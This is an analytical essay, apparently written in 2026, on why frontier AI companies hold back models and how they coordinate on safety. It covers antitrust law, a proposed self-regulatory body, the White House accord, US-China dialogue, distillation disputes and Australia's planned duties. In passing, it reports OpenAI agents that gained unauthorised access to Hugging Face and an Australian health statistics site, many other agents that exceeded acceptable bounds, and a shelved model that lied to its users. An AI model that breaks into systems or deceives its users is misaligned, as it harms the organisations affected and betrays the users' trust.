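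Norms might spread through the job market. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his account of how Anthropic influences its rivals' choices. Amodei says that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi notes that candidates might name a practice mainly because they want the job, which would give rivals a false idea of its importance. Amodei's account also makes it hard to separate norms from self-interest, because a company might copy the practice just to hire engineers.

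Fear explains the timing better. OpenAI's pauses and its shelved release all came within eleven weeks of the break-in, after years in which developers had rarely stopped a release over safety. The incidents also continued. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government health statistics site, and Fladgate cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had exceeded acceptable bounds. Fear explains Anthropic's delay less well, because the company announced it more than four months after the break-in and Amodei said no particular incident or safety risk had prompted it.

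A company may have several self-interested reasons to hold back a model. A model that lies to its users is a bad product, so OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even if it cared only about sales. A company may also want to avoid lawsuits or head off legislation, as in the theory of self-regulation. Anthropic's delay is the hardest to explain by self-interest, because the company announced it on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, when investors had reason to want new products. But Amodei's description of the delays as costly comes from the company itself, and the cost would be smaller if Anthropic's new computing systems were not ready anyway.

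The evidence so far suggests that fear explains why so much restraint came in the second half of 2026, and that self-interest helped decide which products the companies gave up. Norms may have influenced how they responded, especially at Anthropic, but there is little sign yet of a rule that rivals share. OpenAI and Anthropic paused different activities for different periods, and neither used a trigger that the other had accepted.

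Several observations would help to separate the explanations.

| Observation | Shared norms | Fear after July | Self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year passes without a serious incident | Restraint continues | Restraint fades | Depends on customers, investors and the threat of law |
| A rival launches a much stronger model | The company still finishes its safety work | The company waits if it expects another accident | The company shortens or ends the delay |
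| A dangerous model is only for internal use, and outsiders would not learn of a delay | The company delays it anyway | The company delays it if it could escape | The company has less reason to delay unless an accident would be expensive |
| A company has had no incident of its own | It adopts the same limits | It acts if it thinks it could be next | It acts if customers or regulators reward it |

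A rival's launch would be the most informative event, because holding back a model would then do the company more commercial harm, while the model itself would be just as dangerous as before. Researchers would need to know what the company had planned beforehand. If OpenAI had written down its "bar" for GPT-6.1 Astra before the tests and later applied the same bar to a model it badly needed, a norm would more plausibly explain its restraint. If it set the bar after seeing the results, outsiders could not tell whether it had acted on principle or for convenience.

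Restraint on internal models would also be revealing, but the public usually hears about it only from the company. Embedded assessors could help if they saw a decision's records, including the options managers rejected. Lost revenue is another possible measure. A company could publish its original launch date and an estimate of the sales it gave up, though it would have a reason to exaggerate the loss.

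A motive may also change over time. American nuclear utilities founded their inspection body, INPO, out of fear, and it has continued for decades after that fear faded. AI companies have so far created less that would last through a year without alarming events. Anthropic plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). That month it will also have to decide whether to extend its training delay, perhaps with a competitor's new model already on sale.

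## Industry dialogue when relations with governments are strained

When Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, he also asked the US government to let rival developers discuss slowing down without breaking antitrust law. The head of an agency that enforces that law reacted with suspicion, and about a week later four consumers sued the companies. Companies that want to cooperate on safety therefore have to consider their own government as well as each other. Talks with Chinese developers are even harder because the US and Chinese governments distrust each other.

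### What US antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings, but the court held that nobody can justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable. AI companies that agreed to delay their models would have a similar problem, since their main justification would be that racing to release them is dangerous.

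The table gives a rough idea of how the law treats different subjects.

| What rivals might discuss | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of "High" capability | Low | Each firm still decides what to build and sell |
| A jailbreak that works on several models | Low | It helps firms repair faults and reveals little about their business plans |
| A common test for biological risk | Low to moderate | Much depends on whether other firms can help write it and use it |
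| A minimum safeguard before release | Moderate | It could make products better, or keep small firms out |
| Each firm's planned launch dates | High | Rivals could coordinate without ever making an explicit agreement |
| A joint delay or a limit on training | Highest | It restricts how fast firms improve competing products |

Antitrust law makes it even harder for firms to agree on costly safeguards. They can agree on a definition at little legal risk. Each firm would want its rivals to promise a delay before slowing down itself, but a joint delay is the agreement most likely to lead to a court case.

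The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust liability. Courts must judge their standard-setting by the rule of reason. If a body has notified the antitrust agencies of its work, anyone who sues it successfully recovers only the actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount.

The 2004 law protects a body only if its procedures are open, balance different interests, and include an appeals process. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have trouble meeting those conditions if it remained a private project of three companies. The law also does not protect the companies that take part, so customers could still sue Google or OpenAI for triple damages.

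Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests. Under American law, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department intends to challenge it. The government can also sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims, as it did for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Both routes need the administration's cooperation, which AI companies could not take for granted in 2026.

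### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He feared that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the established companies stop competing with one another. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

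His concern about regulation is reasonable. A compulsory test that costs $20 million would take 0.1% of a company's annual revenue if it earns $20 billion, and 20% if it earns $100 million. But this is an objection to rules that decide who may sell a model, and it applies much less to companies sharing jailbreaks with each other, especially if small developers can join.

OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for an antitrust waiver. He said OpenAI had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Several antitrust experts also thought existing law allowed companies to cooperate against catastrophic risks, and pointed to an earlier official statement that permits them to share cybersecurity information.

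Amodei and Lehane may both be right, because they were describing different conversations. Lehane meant safety talks among three companies, which the law mostly allows, while Amodei's essay also proposed that companies coordinate their pace. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. Permission to coordinate a slowdown would be broader than permission to compare test results, because it would cover one of the main ways these companies compete.

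The request for an antitrust waiver found little support in Washington. Lawmakers and some smaller technology firms asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks without a waiver.

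The lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, began on 18 September in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the owner of Grok, of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs do not claim that the executives' safety concerns are fake.

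The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' endorsements as acceptance. They also use his request for a waiver as evidence that he knew the plan was legally risky. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the plaintiffs present this as proof of intent. A company that openly asks whether cooperation is legal may therefore create evidence against itself.

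The plaintiffs must prove an agreement to win. Companies may lawfully read each other's announcements and decide separately to slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused different activities for different periods. These differences make their restraint look less like a shared norm, but should help them in court. If the companies had all stopped training on the same day under the same rule, there would be much clearer evidence of both a norm and the alleged conspiracy.

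The case may also affect what companies are willing to publish. A cautious lawyer would advise executives to stop endorsing one another's safety proposals, or to discuss them only in private. Outsiders would then find it harder to tell what the companies had agreed to.

### From a federal body to self-policing

The US government had been considering a more formal arrangement. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for companies to work with officials on the risks of AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that officials then began negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models.

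By July the administration was considering a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. The Securities and Exchange Commission would oversee the body, as it does FINRA. Thomas notes that Demis Hassabis wanted such a body operating before the end of the year.

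Trump administration officials circulated a draft executive order to create a new AI regulator, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in August that the order had stalled. It did not have enough support inside the administration, according to Stan. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then turned to their own plan for a body without government oversight. Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that the companies could not rely on the US government to lead, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

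When the order stalled, the companies lost both legal enforcement and possible protection from antitrust suits. Courts have ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises parts of the securities business so closely that antitrust suits are barred there. A federally supervised AI body might have gained similar protection, at least if Congress had given it clear powers, but a private body is subject to ordinary antitrust law.

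Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against a standards body, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. Later that month, Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Xi Jinping, and they talked about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then approached Jensen Huang of Nvidia about principles that the companies could agree on before they next met Trump. He sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped to bring them in, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), which cites a report by Semafor. Their text became the White House accord.

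In this account, Zuckerberg came up with the idea of agreeing beforehand. It is unconfirmed whether the White House asked the companies to agree among themselves first, but Trump did adopt a text they had written. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reported that he presented the result as "tremendous self-policing". Trump had earlier dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" and attacked Anthropic's and OpenAI's efforts to slow development, so the companies could expect him to support internal checks but not a joint pause.

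Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). As a result, the American industry has three overlapping groups.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Known to be planning the Standards Authority | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
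| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia, xAI | No | No | Yes |

Each group could write its own definition of an incident or an adequate audit, and the companies would again use the same word in different senses. Firms can also favour whichever group suits them. Under the accord, Meta chooses its own auditor, whereas the Standards Authority might certify auditors under rules written by three of Meta's rivals. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", so he has not ruled out something stricter.

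### A weaker government tester

The government's testing centre could help these groups work from the same evidence. It can test rivals' models without showing one company's secrets to another, and it has no product to sell. Congress and the White House have given it few resources.

The centre, formerly CAISI, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) when the administration replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in since.

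CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. Without those reports, the public has to rely more on the companies' own accounts of their models, and the companies lose a common reference that none of them controls.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. Critics worry that politicians could soften or suppress findings, while others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both are possible, but even a better-funded centre would be of limited use to an industry dialogue if companies suspected that it gave favoured rivals gentler reports.

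Testing AI systems is getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, points out that there is no standard way to test how safely agents behave, even when they only book a flight. A test that checks only the final booking could miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. The Associated Press also quotes Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn, who asks what role government testing has if the administration encourages companies to hire their own evaluators. One role is to run tests that need classified knowledge.

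### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

A government can also strain relations by asking companies to drop limits they have in common. Early in 2026 the Defense Department wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors.

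OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department almost immediately. Altman said it respected the same two limits and asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. But OpenAI agreed to allow use for all lawful purposes and tied the limits largely to existing law and policy. If the law later allowed a form of surveillance that Anthropic's terms prohibited, OpenAI's contract might not prevent it.

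The two companies therefore worded their limits similarly but enforced them differently. OpenAI argued that it could also protect the limits through its technical safeguards and its own staff, but outsiders cannot easily judge how well that works on classified systems. The episode still fits the prisoner's dilemma fairly well. Anthropic was worse off for holding its position, and a rival was ready to take the contract on terms that Anthropic had rejected. A joint refusal might have given both companies more bargaining power, but two suppliers that agree to withhold a product from a customer risk an antitrust claim.

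### A standard from American and Chinese companies

In September 2024, the Chinese firms Ant Group, Baidu and Tencent joined the American firms Google, Meta and Microsoft in developing security standards for large language models, according to GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards*. They worked through the World Digital Technology Academy, a Geneva group founded in 2023 under a United Nations framework. The standards concern risks in the AI supply chain, such as data leaks and tampering with models.

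The choice of subject probably helped, because a company in either country loses money if a supplier leaks its data or secretly alters its model, so it wants protection whatever its competitors do. The companies would find it harder to write standards on dangerous capabilities together, because they would have to discuss what their best models can do.

GZERO Media thought the project was unlikely to ease tensions between the governments, but hoped it might lead to further work between the industries. The announcement does not show whether any of the six companies changed its security practices. The Chinese and American safety commitments compared earlier also overlap, although companies in the two countries mostly wrote them separately.

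### Unofficial talks

Most discussion between the two countries about frontier risks takes place in Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks among experts or firms. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, counted 12 such dialogues between China and the West, according to former American diplomat Jay Kimmel. Participants can explore ideas that officials are not ready to propose, and nobody has to defend the result as national policy.

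Kimmel asked two groups to rate 12 possible subjects for official AI talks, first for how feasible progress was and then for how much it would matter, on a scale of 1 to 5. One group was seven former US officials who had taken part in formal talks with China, and the other was six people involved in Track II work on AI safety.

Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but they disagreed about what was possible. The former officials thought only two subjects had a better than even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II participants were more hopeful about nearly every subject. Four areas ranked highest on feasibility and value combined: help with chemical, biological and other mass-casualty weapons; biosecurity controls on models; misuse by groups other than governments; and nuclear risk.

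The poll is tiny, and Kimmel recruited most of the participants through his own contacts. If one of the seven former officials changed a score from 1 to 5, the group's average would rise by nearly 0.6. The direction of the disagreement is still believable, because former negotiators have seen talks collapse and people who give their time to unofficial dialogues presumably think talking works.

Kimmel's examples give the former officials some support. China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, although none of those talks concerned her visit. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, the US defence secretary tried to use a crisis telephone link, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. An AI incident hotline could fail in the same way.

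Agreements on shared wording have failed too. In 2015 the two governments agreed not to support the theft of trade secrets by computer "with the intent of" giving their companies an advantage. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, so nobody could enforce the agreement. Kimmel sees a similar danger in terms such as "secure and controllable", which Xi used in a speech on AI in July 2026. One government might mean that a system protects its users, and the other that it protects domestic technology from foreign threats. They could sign a statement on controllable AI and still disagree about which systems meet that description.

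### The official dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The two governments had held no formal talks on the subject for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from reaching "non-state actors", such as terrorist groups. China gave no details of the agenda, and the dialogue had not begun by early September.

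Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposed talks on terms and risk frameworks, and technical exchanges on how to evaluate models. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recommends starting from the three categories in the International AI Safety Report: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as the effects on jobs. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that China would reject risk frameworks that the US defined alone. An international report may therefore be easier for Beijing to accept than a scheme from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are all American.

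MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose an even more limited dialogue. It would consist of regular technical exchanges on a short list of risks, without bargaining or the goal of shared norms. Each government would act for its own reasons. Their model is the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping each affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader made his policy conditional on the other's.

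This approach avoids enforcement problems because nobody promises anything. It would work for a precaution that each country wants anyway, such as testing whether a model can help terrorists. It offers less where one side fears falling behind. A developer that would delay its model only if its Chinese rival did the same needs an agreement and a way to check that the rival is complying.

Who attends also affects what the talks can achieve. In Geneva in May 2024, the US sent technical experts and China sent mainly political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted towards trade and politics. Xiao describes a related problem in both countries, where governments hold the authority but much of the knowledge about frontier models is in companies and universities. Kimmel suggests that the US government ask companies and researchers for public comments before the talks, as it did on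 trade. Industry dialogues could contribute tests and definitions that officials do not have time to develop.

### Chips, models and distillation

US export controls on advanced chips are meant to slow China's AI development, so Chinese officials have reason to suspect that a proposal for joint safety limits has the same aim. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chip controls out of the safety talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who favours tighter controls, also thinks the two subjects can be kept separate. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. Her request looks sensible because formally separating subjects did not protect the 2022 climate talks.

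American companies have also limited what they share with China, sometimes because their own government required it. Anthropic gave about 150 organisations in 15 countries access to its Mythos model to repair security flaws, but none was Chinese, and Amodei refused a request from a Chinese think tank. On 12 June the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a version with more safeguards that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable 5 from the public. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. MacCarthy and Schonander think Chinese access should not even be on the agenda. Joint testing of the most capable models is therefore not feasible for now, although researchers could still compare methods or test older models.

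Distillation is a more direct source of conflict between the companies. A developer distils a model by training another model on its answers, which can reproduce some of the original's ability at much lower cost. For example, a company might ask a rival's model a million programming questions and train its own model on the answers. Many developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but the practice becomes contentious when someone distils a competitor's model without permission.

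The Frontier Model Forum published an issue brief, *Adversarial Distillation*, on 23 February 2026. American developers have two reasons to address the subject together. They lose money if a rival copies their expensive work, and the copy may lack the original's safeguards. These commercial and safety reasons are hard to separate, and both encourage the Forum's members to treat Chinese developers as a threat.

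The accusations intensified after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. American officials and commentators argued over whether Chinese firms had distilled US models, Xiao writes, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. Chinese authorities also reported what they described as a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.

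A common definition of improper distillation could help if it distinguished fraud, such as opening thousands of fake accounts, from ordinary use of a rival's product. But only American companies belong to the Forum, and Chinese developers are unlikely to accept a definition written by the firms accusing them. Information about suspected distillation could also reach officials who are considering sanctions, which would give Chinese companies another reason to avoid shared security work.

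Individual researchers have also become more cautious. Xiao reports that Chinese and American experts have fewer chances to meet, and she wants venues where they can disagree without risking their ability to travel or their institutions' reputations. She suggests meeting online or in third countries. Open models sometimes allow cooperation without a meeting. According to Xiao, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

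### The Dumfries House Principles

Other governments are freer to bring the companies together. In September 2026, soon after Amodei's essay, King Charles III invited AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland. The UK's AI minister attended, according to Fladgate. On 4 December the King launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace.

The National reported that executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended. The principles are meant to ensure that AI serves human dignity and benefits society, and are not designed to shape future regulation. Under one of them, developers and deployers (the organisations that put a model to use) "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms".

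Suppose a hospital gives an AI agent access to patient records, and the agent posts some of them online. The developer might blame the hospital for granting too much access, while the hospital might blame the developer for an agent that ignored instructions. The principle of shared responsibility doesn't specify how to divide it, and they could disagree about whether anyone should have foreseen the leak, so a court or an insurer would need a more exact rule.

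A king can attract executives who might avoid a regulator's meeting, without threatening anyone, but he has no power to check what they do next. The British government separately plans to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to bring together countries willing to regulate AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham intends to outline his ideas at a meeting in Florida later in December. Although the principles were not written for this purpose, they might give those countries some agreed language to start from.

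### Australia's planned standards

On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would legislate compulsory safety measures for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country and create a regulator that could impose "significant penalties". The announcement contained no draft law or starting date, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The six proposed duties resemble voluntary commitments that companies had already made.

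| Proposed Australian duty | Nearest voluntary commitment |
|---|---|
| Maintain security controls during development and deployment | Protecting unreleased model weights (White House, 2023) |
| Identify and manage serious risks | Measuring risks and setting thresholds (Seoul, 2024) |
| Allow independent evaluation | External red teams (White House, 2023) and outside auditors (accord, 2026) |
| Notify the government rapidly of incidents | Sharing information on risks (White House, 2023), with no deadline |
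| Maintain and publish a safety and security framework | Publishing a framework (Seoul, 2024) |
| Respond to updated standards and rules | Companies' own plans for updating their policies |

The government was responding to the OpenAI agent that had entered its health statistics site in June, and it called the company's disclosure inadequate. It accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the case, including that officials consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents.

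Compulsory reporting could conflict with the Frontier Model Forum's preference for handling near misses voluntarily. But the review also recommended exploring legal protection for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, which could make them more willing to share information. Piper Alderman notes that the November announcement did not mention such protection, so it is unclear whether the law will include it.

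### How soft norms become law

Australia's list resembles companies' voluntary commitments, which is some evidence that such commitments influence legislation. Lawmakers can borrow duties that companies have already accepted, and companies find it awkward to call a measure impossible after promising it. But the evidence is weaker than it seems, because each of the six duties reflects advice from an Australian parliamentary committee, which could also have drawn on the laws of Europe and California. Some duties, such as keeping a system secure, are obvious enough that a committee might have chosen them without reading any company's policy.

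Governments may legislate more reliably after voluntary norms are broken than after they succeed. According to Fladgate, Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute added to pressure on the government to give the institute a basis in law. Australia acted after it judged a company's disclosure inadequate. This roughly fits the theory of self-regulation, in which voluntary safeguards prevent legislation only while the public thinks they are good enough.

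Laws that replace voluntary norms do not always last. Biden followed the voluntary commitments of 2023 with an executive order. In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026), Ben Buchanan, who helped write the commitments, says this was because officials knew that pledges alone would not be enough. Trump overturned the order, but companies continued to publish safety frameworks, and in 2026 Trump's own accord returned to much the same voluntary approach. Buchanan, who has consulted for Anthropic, thinks the government will have to act again. The accord allows for this by suggesting that it may "make sense to codify these steps" later.

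Industry dialogues can still be useful after a law passes, because legislators leave many terms for others to define. Australia has yet to decide what counts as a frontier AI company, a "serious risk" or a notifiable incident, or what "rapidly" means. Companies will probably offer their existing definitions. Adopting these would save officials time and help developers meet several countries' rules with one set of tests, but it would also keep any gaps in them, such as the undefined "significant" in the Frontier Model Forum's biology threshold.
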